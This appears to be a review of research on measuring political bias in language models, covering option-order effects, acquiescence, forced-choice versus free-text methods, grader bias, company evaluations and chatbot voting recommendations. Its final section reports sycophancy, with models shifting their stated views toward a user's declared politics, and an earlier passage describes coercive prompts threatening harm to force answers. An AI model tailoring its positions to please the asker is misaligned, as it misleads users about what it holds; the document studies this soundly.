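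Some measures of robustness combine random variation with the effect of changing the prompt. Rupprecht and colleagues count the questions on which a model's answers have exactly the same distribution before and after a change. When they reversed the options, this was 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and none for Llama 3.2 1B. But a model that picks either of two options with equal probability has only an 11% chance of producing the same split in two batches of 25 runs with an unchanged prompt. Rupprecht and colleagues also found that smaller models varied more when asked the identical question again, so the smaller models' low scores are probably due in part to randomness.

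Typing errors can serve as a control when testing how wording affects a model's answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, gave nine models 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed by a change known to sway people, such as reversing the options or adding a middle one, and others differed only by typing errors, which people generally read past. No model matched the human pattern of reacting to the first kind of change and ignoring the second on all five of the biases tested, and typing errors significantly changed the answers of every model. Llama 2 70B came closest, but it still reacted to typing errors on three of the five sets of questions. A shift in a model's answers after a rewording therefore shows that the model responded to a nuance of meaning only if the shift is clearly larger than the effect of a few typos.

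### What reversing the options removes

The usual remedy for a position effect is to ask each question in different option orders and average the results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. With "yes" as option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With "no" as option A, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. After rescaling each pair to sum to 1, the probability of "yes" is 88% in the first order and 16% in the second, and the average is 52%. A study that used only one order would have reported a confident "yes" or a confident "no", depending on the order. The average probability of A is 86%, which is an A-bias of 0.36 relative to the 50% expected without a position effect.

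Averaging over option orders doesn't correct for the effects of wording. In the invented example below, a model answers "agree" or "disagree" to two versions of one proposal, and the option listed first gains 0.15.

| Wording | P(agree), "agree" first | P(agree), "agree" last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The government should raise taxes on the rich" | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| "The rich should pay more tax than they do now" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

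Each average is free of the position effect, but the averages still differ by 0.15 and put the model on opposite sides of the issue. More runs wouldn't show which result is typical, because the effect of the wording is the same in both orders. That would require testing more wordings.

Even the position effect doesn't cancel as neatly as in this table, because probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0. Huang uses a formula that respects those limits:

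p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)).

Here θ is the model's stance on a scale from −1 to 1, m is the strength of the pull, and s describes how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. The sign of m depends on which option benefits. With a stance of 0.5, an s of 0.25 and no pull, the model agrees 88% of the time. With a pull of 0.5, it agrees 98% of the time in one order and 50% in the other, for an average of 74%. With a pull of 1, it agrees 99.8% and 12% of the time, for an average of 56%. If the pull is equally strong in both orders, the average stays above 50% for a positive stance and below 50% for a negative one, but it gets closer to 50% as the pull grows. Averaging over both orders can therefore recover the direction of the stance but understate its size.

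Items with more than two options need more than a reversal of the option order. Reversing four options swaps the two ends and the two middle options, so an answer from either end never appears in the middle. Rotating the options through all four positions puts each answer in each position once, but it produces scales that start with "somewhat agree" and end with "strongly agree", which no survey would use. Researchers can try both methods, and software such as *QSTN* (2025) can automatically reverse or randomise options and swap label schemes.

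Once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had averaged over the orders of the answer options, untuned models gave nearly equal probabilities to all the answers, whatever the question. Models tuned to follow instructions varied more, but even GPT-4, the closest match to the census, was nearer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions. A model that splits its answers equally will be closest to whichever group of people is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern on the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Political moderates and people with low incomes were among the groups that untuned models seemed to match best, and their answers were the most even in their categories. The models matched people over 65 poorly, and that group's answers were among the least even.

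This is a serious objection to treating a close match as evidence of shared opinions, but it is weaker evidence that models have no opinions to measure. A model has no sex or health insurance, so an equal split on census questions is unsurprising. A strong pull towards one answer letter would also push the average across option orders towards an equal split, even if the model had a lean.

### Agreement, negation and reversed statements

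Reordering the options does not correct for a tendency to agree or disagree with whatever a question proposes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting questions in a yes/no format significantly changed models' answers in all the tasks and languages tested.

Huang separated this tendency from the effect of answer order by asking both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" about each dilemma, with "yes" printed first and then with "no" first. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning switched off, showed the largest effect. When "yes" came first, the model endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often if endorsing it required a "yes" than if it required a "no". The reported components imply a gap of 49 points when "no" came first. The average over the two orders is 70 points, which measures the model's bias against the word "yes" regardless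 of the dilemmas' content.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost free of the problem, with a bias of only 3 points on the same measure. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B, and balanced the letters and positions, the model favoured the affirmative option by 42 points. In the yes/no version, a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" may have cancelled each other out. A model can therefore show little bias on one check and still have another kind of response bias.

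The remedy is to include statements from both political sides and to score them against each other. Faulborn and colleagues do this with a measure based on the idea in political science that an ideology is a connected and stable set of positions. For the statements of one side, they take the number of agreements A, disagreements D and neutral answers N, and compute

Bias = (A − D)/(A + D + N).

They then subtract the figure for left-wing statements from the figure for right-wing ones and divide by two, which gives a score from −1 (furthest left) to 1 (furthest right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and 30% of right-wing ones, and disagrees with the rest. The two figures are 0.2 and −0.4, and the score is −0.3. If an added tendency to agree raises agreement by 10 percentage points on each side, the figures become 0.4 and −0.2, but the score is still −0.3.

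GPT-4 wrote a political opposite of each original statement to balance the set. These opposites are not always exact. One original praises a strong leader who needn't bother with parliament and elections, and its opposite calls it crucial to have a democratic leader who works cohesively with parliament, so someone could reasonably reject both.

Exact negations are a stricter test, which Ceron and colleagues applied to their 239 voting-advice statements. For each statement they prepared three paraphrases, a version with "not" added, and a version that reversed the meaning by changing a verb or adjective. They used six instructions, swapped the order of the answer labels, and sampled 30 answers to every prompt. For comparison, they asked six students to answer 50 of the statements in several versions.

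Llama 2 70B, the largest open model tested, was about as consistent as the students on paraphrased statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect self-agreement and 0 is chance, it scored 0.89 and they scored 0.90. On negated statements the score should be close to −1, because every answer should flip. The students reached only −0.69, which shows that the task is hard for people too, but no model scored below −0.36. Answers also varied with the instruction. GPT-3.5 took the same side under all six instructions on 83% of the statements, and Llama 2 7B on only 36%. These models are now old, and reliability rose with size even among them, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The gap between the paraphrase and negation results is still a reason to test the two separately, since a model that passes one may fail the other.

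### Whether unstable answers mean no leaning

A model's answers can change with the wording of a survey and still lean consistently to one side. If five wordings give a model scores of −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, where negative means left, the score furthest from zero is five times the one closest to it, but all five are on the left. To conclude that language models have no political leaning and that the surveys measure only their own wording, we would also have to assume that the answers vary around a neutral point.

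In the most direct test, Faulborn and colleagues combined ten instructions, nine of which asked for free text, with three versions of each of 89 statements. They collected three answers to each combination from 11 models, 88,110 in all. The models tuned to follow instructions leaned left on average under the different instructions, and no instruction moved any of them to the right, though the size of the lean changed. GPT-3.5 moved the most, generally further left, and GPT-4 was almost neutral when asked for its opinion. The untuned models did not lean consistently to one side. Llama 2 7B was moderately left-wing when asked to "give your opinion" and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond". The sceptical conclusion seems right for that model but doesn't follow for the tuned ones. Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of the answers because their classifier could not identify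 the stance with enough confidence. The untuned models lost the most answers, so their scores are especially uncertain.

Ceron and colleagues also found a left lean, using only statements that had passed all their reliability tests. Filtering statements this way can make a lean look bigger, because the ones removed are likely to be those on which the model is close to undecided. Suppose a model takes the left-wing side on 40 of 100 statements and the right-wing side on 20, whatever the wording, and splits evenly on the other 40. It takes the left-wing side on 67% of the stable statements but on only 60% of all 100. A study that filters its statements should report both figures.

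Exact answers also vary more than general positions do. *The Generation Gap* (2024) reports that eight prompts produced inconsistent answers on 56.3% of 249 World Values Survey questions. Yet on 95.5% of the questions, more than half the answers fell on a single option or the ones next to it. This standard is lenient on a short scale. With four choices, a middle option and its neighbours make up three of them, and "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" may count as neighbours even though they are on opposite sides. Still, the result suggests that many of the inconsistencies are small.

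Haller and colleagues tried to make the answers less sensitive to wording, rather than averaging over wordings. They used the Smartvote questionnaire responses of 192 members of the Swiss parliament. For each member, they showed a model that person's answers to 60 questions, then had it predict the answer to one of seven questions about values. Their bias score is the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of members who said yes. They repeated this with 50 paraphrases of each of the seven questions and measured the standard deviation of the scores, in percentage points.

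| Model | No context | Random answers as context | Members' real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

The context reduced the spread for all three models, and by more than half for the largest. Random answers had much of the same effect, so part of the gain seems to come from showing the model what an answer should look like. The answers became more stable but still depended on the context. Random and real answers sometimes gave bias scores with opposite signs, and the last answered question in the context had a strong influence. The politics also comes from the member whose answers the model has just read, so the method doesn't measure a default lean. Of the models tested, only GPT-3.5 had a mostly liberal bias on this measure. That doesn't contradict the left lean that other researchers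 found without such context.

The spread of about 25 points without context is large for a single item, but it matters less for an average over many. If each of 62 items has one wording and the effects of the wordings are unrelated, they contribute about 25/√62, or 3 points, to the standard error of the average. But an instruction or option order that applies to every item can shift all the answers in the same direction, and adding items won't average that out. A researcher with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more from trying several instructions and both option orders across the whole questionnaire than from writing 50 paraphrases of a few questions.

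## Forced choices, free text and everyday tasks

Most studies so far have made models choose from a few fixed options. Chatbot users usually ask for explanations, drafts or advice, and a model that picks "agree" on a questionnaire may write a balanced essay about the same proposal. The answer format therefore affects whether a study finds a political position, and which one.

### Ways to obtain an answer

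Researchers mostly use four methods, which differ in how they treat a model that refuses or argues both sides.

| Method | What the researcher does | What becomes of a refusal or balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | Reads the probability of each option label | Rescaling removes it |
| Instruction | Tells the model to reply with one option | The model can still give one, and the researcher must discard it or count it separately |
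| Restricted output | Uses software that blocks every token that can't lead to a valid option | The model can't produce one |
| Free text | Lets the model write, then has people or another model classify the text | It can have a category of its own |

Suppose that, in free text, a model agrees with a statement in 20% of its replies, disagrees in 10% and sets out both sides in 70%. A free-text study would report all three figures, but a forced choice between agreeing and disagreeing would hide that the model usually takes no side. If the probabilities of the two option labels are in the same 2:1 ratio, rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 67% agreement. Sampling at a temperature of 1 with output restricted to those labels also gives 67% on average. Greedy decoding gives 100%, because it always picks the more likely label.

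The proportions often don't carry over, either. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a model's most probable first token often didn't match the answer it then wrote. For example, a written reply may start with "My answer is", so its first token is a poor indicator of the choice.

### When nobody forces a choice

Ten of the 12 early studies that used the Political Compass Test forced models to choose an option. Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the test's 62 items and four options without telling them to pick one. They counted an answer as valid only if it picked a single option. Three of the four OpenAI models gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked an option on only 76% of the items.

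Few of the invalid answers were refusals. Two of the researchers read 100 of them and found that 63 presented arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side and 6 refused. In 95 of the 100, the model also said it could not express an opinion. A study that discards invalid answers therefore loses some that take a clear position, as well as balanced ones.

Röttger and colleagues then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models picked an option at least 81% of the time, but the GPT-4 models hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned harm. A comparison limited to valid answers would have left out GPT-4 almost entirely, and the results for the other models would have depended on the threat.

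In the last experiment, two models wrote free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece, about each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. On the economic propositions, about two thirds of the changes were from a left-leaning answer to a right-leaning one.

Every one of these reversals went from agreement to disagreement, so they may not mean that the models' politics were further right in free text. A general tendency to agree with a listed option, or to argue against a statement in an essay, could also have produced them. The apparent political shift would then depend on which statements the models had first agreed with. The free-text prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so both the labels and the essays were forced answers. The experiment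 therefore can't show what the models write when nobody asks for their opinion.

### Eight methods tested against real respondents

Ahnert and colleagues compared simulated survey samples with real people's answers. They generated 32 million simulated answers using eight methods, ten open models and four surveys. The surveys covered vote choice in the US in 2016 and in Germany in 2017 and 2025, as well as seven questions about social change that Pew asked Americans in 2021. Each prompt described a real respondent and asked the model to predict that person's answer.

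Three of the methods read token probabilities. Another three restrict the output, one to a single option, one to some reasoning followed by an option, and one to a percentage for every option. The last two let the model write freely and then have the same model convert its text into an option or a set of percentages.

At the individual level, Ahnert and colleagues used the macro-averaged F1 score. For each option, F1 combines precision P (how many of the people assigned that option really chose it) and recall R (how many of the people who chose it the model found):

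F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The macro average gives every option equal weight. If 90% of people vote for one of two parties and a model always predicts that party, its accuracy is 90%, but its macro-averaged F1 is 0.47 because its F1 for the smaller party is zero.

For subgroups, such as women or the residents of one state, they averaged the individual predictions and compared the result with the real distribution. For vote choice, they measured the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions identical. The table shows how the results of three methods differed from those of the common method, reading first-token probabilities, after adjusting for the model and the format of the options. Higher F1 and lower distance are better.

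| Method | F1, US 2016 | F1, Germany 2025 | Distance, US 2016 | Distance, Germany 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to one option | +0.148 | +0.218 | +0.045 | −0.287 |
| Percentage for every option | +0.118 | +0.216 | −0.028 | −0.296 |
| Free text, then one option | +0.127 | +0.184 | +0.072 | −0.306 |

Restricting the output to one option worked best overall for individuals, and asking for percentages was the most reliable method for subgroups. But on the American election, no method matched subgroups significantly better than first-token probabilities, and free text did significantly worse. The differences on the Pew questions were small. Reasoning before the answer didn't consistently help.

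Reading token probabilities also made the answers more sensitive to the format of the options. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options and replaced their names with letters or numbers, then measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the larger models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 with restricted output and 0.76 with free text. Some of the instability described in the previous section may therefore come from the way researchers read the answer. Invalid answers counted as wrong predictions, which contributed to the poor F1 scores of token probabilities.

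Ahnert and colleagues recommend restricted output for predicting survey answers, which is reasonable because the person being imitated did choose an option. They leave open whether their findings apply to measuring a model's own leaning. A researcher measuring that leaning also wants to know whether the model would choose to answer at all, which restricted output hides.

### What models write on request

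Researchers can find out what users see by giving models the kinds of tasks that users set. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,916 request templates and 212 issues from real chats, with each issue worded neutrally, positively and negatively, for example as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". The researchers used 1,000 of the templates, which produced 636,000 prompts, and collected five responses to each prompt from every model. They then used another model to sort the responses into six classes, ranging from "only pro" through "neutral" to "only con", with a separate class for refusals.

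Even with neutral wording, each of the eight models took a single stance in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and its main stance was favourable on 67, unfavourable on 44 and neutral on 69. Some one-sidedness is expected, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote almost entirely in favour of gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans. Its texts on the ethics of abortion were nearly always neutral, so a forced choice on abortion would have produced a position that a user asking for an essay would rarely see.

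On 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered yes-or-no questions on the website iSideWith. For both groups, they subtracted the share against from the share in favour, giving a score between −1 and 1. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. This agrees with the left lean that questionnaires usually show. One weakness is that the comparison treats a share of texts like a share of voters. A model that writes only balanced essays scores zero, as does a party whose voters are evenly divided, so balanced writing makes a model look closer to whichever party is more divided.

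*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology, applied the same approach to the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three wordings to make 24,717 prompts. They put each prompt once to each of six models, at a temperature of zero, and collected 148,302 responses. Comparing the tasks shows how much a model's stance varies between kinds of request, but without repeats the study can't show how much it varies on the same request.

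Refusals made up only 0.9% of the usable responses. Another 1,952 responses were blank and could be miscounted as refusals. DeepSeek produced 1,720 of these, nearly always because it had reached the length limit.

With the neutral wording, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on 9 and wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposal, although the list includes proposals to leave existing policies and proposals to strengthen them. One likely reason is the wording. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is already a request for one side. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). Free text can therefore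 contain a tendency to agree, as questionnaire answers can.

Differences between the models are more informative, because all six received the same prompts. Grok was less favourable than the others to a third legal gender (−0.46) and more favourable to repeal (+1.92). These proposals are politically opposed, so a stronger tendency to agree can't explain both results. Grok was also more supportive of restrictive migration policies and harsher punishments.

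The comparison with Sweden's parties is harder to interpret. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each party's positions were coded as ±1 or ±2, never zero. A model that wrote only balanced texts would have a position of zero, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions, between 1 and 2. All the reported distances are in this range, from 1.45 to 1.92. The Social Democrats could therefore be closest because their positions were the mildest. Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the result as centrism, but balanced texts, or one-sided texts that cancel each other out, could produce the same distances.

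Neither study gave its models a questionnaire on the same issues, so neither measures how well a questionnaire predicts everyday writing. Together with the Political Compass experiment, they suggest that a questionnaire may correctly show the overall direction of a model's political lean on divisive American issues. It's a poor guide to the model's lean on a single issue, and it can't show how often the model will write a balanced text.

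### Evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have begun to measure political bias in free text. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

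Bias was low on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. A questionnaire with one fixed wording would miss the difference between mild and charged questions, as well as faults such as answers that inflame the user.

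OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including recipes and code. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The evaluation also excludes web search.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair cover the same topic from opposing political sides. A model gets a low score for even-handedness if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic also measures how often responses mention opposing views and how often the model refuses.

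| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The Claude models ran with the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) from Anthropic's consumer product, which tells them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. The table therefore compares some models set up as consumer products with others that had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the scores.

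An even-handedness score of 66% also doesn't show which side received the worse answers. And a model can help both sides equally well on request but still favour one when the user requests neither. In the Swedish study, every model followed at least 83% of requests to argue for a proposal and 97% of requests to argue against one, yet their default texts differed considerably. Researchers need neutral requests as well as opposing pairs to cover both kinds of behaviour.

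Later tests by outsiders conflict with the companies' reassuring results. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the Washington Post tested six leading models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* quotes the Post as saying that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question. This finding is hard to reconcile with the mostly balanced texts that OpenAI's model wrote in Sweden, but the model versions, languages and tasks all differed, and the Post used questions that researchers had designed around contentious issues.

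### What the grader adds

A person or program has to classify free text, and classification errors become part of the result. Suppose a model writes 30% of its texts for a proposal, 30% against and 40% balanced. If the classifier mistakes 10% of the supportive texts and 30% of the opposing ones for balanced texts, the results will show 27% for and 21% against. The 6-point lean comes entirely from the classifier, and collecting more texts won't remove it.

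For IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues tested 13 possible graders against human labels on 500 responses. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.77, which rose to 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same stance. It almost never confused support with opposition. Bruinsma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same categories but had not yet finished checking it against human coders, so their Swedish figures are less certain.

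Graders that usually agree can still apply different standards. Anthropic's main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human raters in a similar exercise. The two models' grades differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a vague reply about a complex issue as even-handed, while Claude marked it down for not doing the task. Much of Llama 4's low score may therefore depend on whether an evasive answer counts as neutral.

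High agreement between models doesn't rule out a shared bias, and both companies used their own models as the main grader. Human raters avoid that problem, but their own politics affect their ratings. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions, but Republicans saw a stronger slant. A sensible check is to have people from both sides label a sample of texts from every model, then compare the grader's error rates for left-wing and right-wing texts.

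### What a forced answer can reveal

In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in the US midterm elections. The prompt named the race and told the model to pick one candidate without hedging. Both models could search the web. Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report, says that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%.

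Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the counts from Convovo's published data for the 479 races in the main sample. Convovo asked each model about each race three times.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 (75%) | 86 (6%) |
| Republican | 29 (2%) | 952 (66%) |
| Refusal | 313 (22%) | 375 (26%) |
| Other | 13 (1%) | 24 (2%) |

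The refusals are too few to reverse either result. If every GPT refusal had been a vote for the Republican, 76% of its major-party picks would still have been Democrats. If every Grok refusal had been a vote for the Democrat, 67% of its picks would still have been Republicans.

The cause of the picks is less clear. Convovo repeated the test without web search, this time listing the candidates' names and parties. 林 reports that Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT in only 43. In an earlier sample of 30 races without search, GPT still picked a Democrat in 24, while Grok refused in 27 and picked a Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's lean is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from what it searches for. The results fit that explanation, but Grok refused too often for the test to show which way it leans without search. Each request to Grok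 also included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers had not written and could not see.

Findings about Grok's politics have varied with the task as well as the version. Röttger (2025) reports that the final version of *IssueBench* added Grok and found its writing very similar to that of the other models. *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers behind the study with human raters, says that Americans judged Grok's answers the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025.

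OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested an interface for developers, with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that this doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The objection is sound for ChatGPT. Both companies' consumer apps declined to answer the same question, and Bot Mutiny cites a Pew finding that only 8% of Americans say they use chatbots for election information. But developers build their own products on that interface, and those products may lack ChatGPT's safeguards. Parikh also said that simple prompts later got the consumer apps to give recommendations that largely matched the earlier results.

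Researchers have good reasons to keep using forced choices. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and practical way to compare models on a large scale, while accepting that the results describe positions on the test rather than open-ended political reasoning. A forced choice can also expose a tendency that balanced phrasing hides. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* accepts this, but argues that a model's ability to compensate for the tendency matters more. Röttger and colleagues go further, arguing that a choice a model makes only when forced doesn't justify conclusions about the model.

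Their argument is convincing for claims about ordinary use, but less so for a product that requires a choice, such as a tool that fills in voting-advice questionnaires. The disagreement is easier to handle if researchers report both the share of answers that take a side and the lean among those answers. Multiplying the two gives the net lean over all answers. GPT-6.1 Sol picked a major-party candidate in 77% of its answers, and Democrats led among those picks by 95 percentage points, so its net lean was 73 points. In the ChatGPT app, which declines the question, the net lean is zero, whatever the model would pick if forced to choose. Parikh suspects that the hidden preference still affects answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. Testing that would require asking those questions in the app, because neither the forced picks nor the refusals show how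 it would answer them.

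## Who the model thinks is asking

People's answers to a survey can depend on who is interviewing them, which survey researchers call an interviewer effect. In a 1988 analysis of the American National Election Studies, Anderson, Silver and Abramson found that Black respondents answered questions about race differently when the interviewer was white.

Language models tend to shift their answers towards the user's views, which is called sycophancy. Training probably contributes, because developers adjust models using people's ratings of answers, and raters tend to prefer answers they agree with. Even a prompt that doesn't mention the asker may suggest who is asking through its format, because few people other than researchers send a chatbot a policy question with lettered options and ask for a single letter.

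### One question, six askers

Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the Political Compass Test, 25 items from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and their large set of Pew poll items. They first put all 1,643 items to each model without mentioning an asker. They then repeated 587 of the items, including the 500 poll items with the largest partisan gaps, under six conditions. The two phases produced 30,990 responses in total.

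The six conditions differed only in what came before the question. One had no introduction. In three others, the asker was a university researcher auditing AI, an employee of a progressive think tank, or an employee of a conservative one. The last two began "As a progressive Democrat" or "As a conservative Republican", followed by "I want your view on the following question." The table shows the range across the six models for the 500 poll items.

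| Stated asker | Items on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of no asker |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker was a conservative Republican, the share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most items. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six moved from left of centre to right of centre. GPT-4o stayed on the left but moved about halfway to the centre. The think tanks had similar but smaller effects.

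The introduction as a university researcher served as a control. The changes it caused were small and had no consistent direction, so the shift under the conservative cue seems to come from the cue's political content rather than from having an introduction at all. The shift isn't due to chance in sampling either, since three further rounds and one with greedy decoding gave much the same result.

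### How one-sided the effect is

Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the models moved eight times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one. The conservative cue brought answers 0.081 closer to Republicans in normalised Wasserstein distance, and the progressive cue brought them 0.010 closer to Democrats. But the second figure is so small that the ratio is unstable. When results were averaged over four rounds instead of one, the progressive cue had no effect on the distance from Democrats. Its effect in the original round was still not negligible, because the share of items on which models were closer to Democrats rose by 10 to 17 points.

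The distance measure can miss movement to the left. Suppose 50% of Democrats strongly support a policy, 30% somewhat support it, 15% somewhat oppose it and 5% strongly oppose it. A model that answers "somewhat support" is at a distance of 0.25 from them. If it switches to "strongly support", it has moved one step to the left, but the distance is still 0.25. No single answer can bring the distance to zero, because the Democrats disagree with each other.

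The models also had less room to move left than right. They started at 70–77%, so they could gain at most 23 to 30 points. The progressive cue produced between a third and three quarters of that possible gain, and the conservative cue produced roughly 40% to 80% of the possible fall. The two cues' effects look much more alike as shares of the possible change, and Törnberg and Schimmel regard a ceiling effect as a natural explanation for the asymmetry.

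A newer experiment found the opposite asymmetry in most models. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) placed short user biographies before questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. The 2,700 biographies combined three political positions with different races, genders, ages and levels of education. In six of the eight models analysed, liberal users shifted the answers more than conservative users did, compared with politically neutral ones. GPT-6 Luna's answers shifted by 0.51 points on a five-point scale for liberal users and by 0.17 for conservative users.

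The two studies used different models, questions and points of comparison. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared partisan users with a user described as neutral, while Törnberg and Schimmel compared them with prompts that described no user. A model's answers may lie further right for a neutral user than when no user is described, which would leave more room to move left. Whatever the reason, it is too early to say that models in general accommodate conservatives more than liberals.

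### Whether the standard prompt already suggests a progressive

Törnberg and Schimmel propose that the standard prompt, which names no asker, leads models to expect someone who wants a left-leaning answer. To test this, they gave models the 30 most partisan poll items and asked which option "the person asking this question wants to hear", then asked for the model's own answer. With no asker named, the models chose the option most associated with Democrats 75% of the time. They chose it 87% of the time when the asker was the progressive Democrat and 19% when the asker was the conservative Republican.

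When asked to describe who was probably asking, models mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst in 94% of 353 descriptions, and most gave the multiple-choice format as the reason. This fits the finding that introducing the asker as a university researcher changed little, since the models may already have assumed it.

These replies are weaker evidence about why the models answer as they do. A model's account of its reasons can differ from the computation that produced its answer, so Törnberg and Schimmel treat the replies only as evidence of how models interpret the prompt. The 75% also has a simpler explanation. The models already favoured Democratic answers on most partisan items, so a model that named its own preferred option as the asker's would give about the same result. Researchers could test between these explanations by telling the model which option the asker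 hopes to hear, chosen at random, and checking whether the model's own answer tends to match it.

The models' descriptions of the asker also don't clearly suggest a progressive. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed the unnamed asker at 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the middle. A model could still predict that a moderate researcher wants a left-leaning answer, but that explanation is more complicated than one in which the asker resembles a progressive Democrat.

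Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right for the conservative asker (r = 0.80). They argue that a model with a firm ideology should have moved less. With six models, however, the usual 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. Some correlation is also likely from arithmetic alone. If two models start at 70% and 77% and both end at 30%, the one that started further left has moved further, regardless of how firm its ideology is.

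Another possibility is that the models were following an instruction. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a request to answer like one. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024), a test based on German political statements, described politicians in its prompts using either "I am" or "You are". Both versions influenced the answers similarly, so models may not separate the user's identity from a role they are asked to play. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that instruction-following almost certainly contributes, but doubt that it explains everything. A clearer prompt would state the user's politics in a separate sentence and ask for the answer the model would give to anyone.

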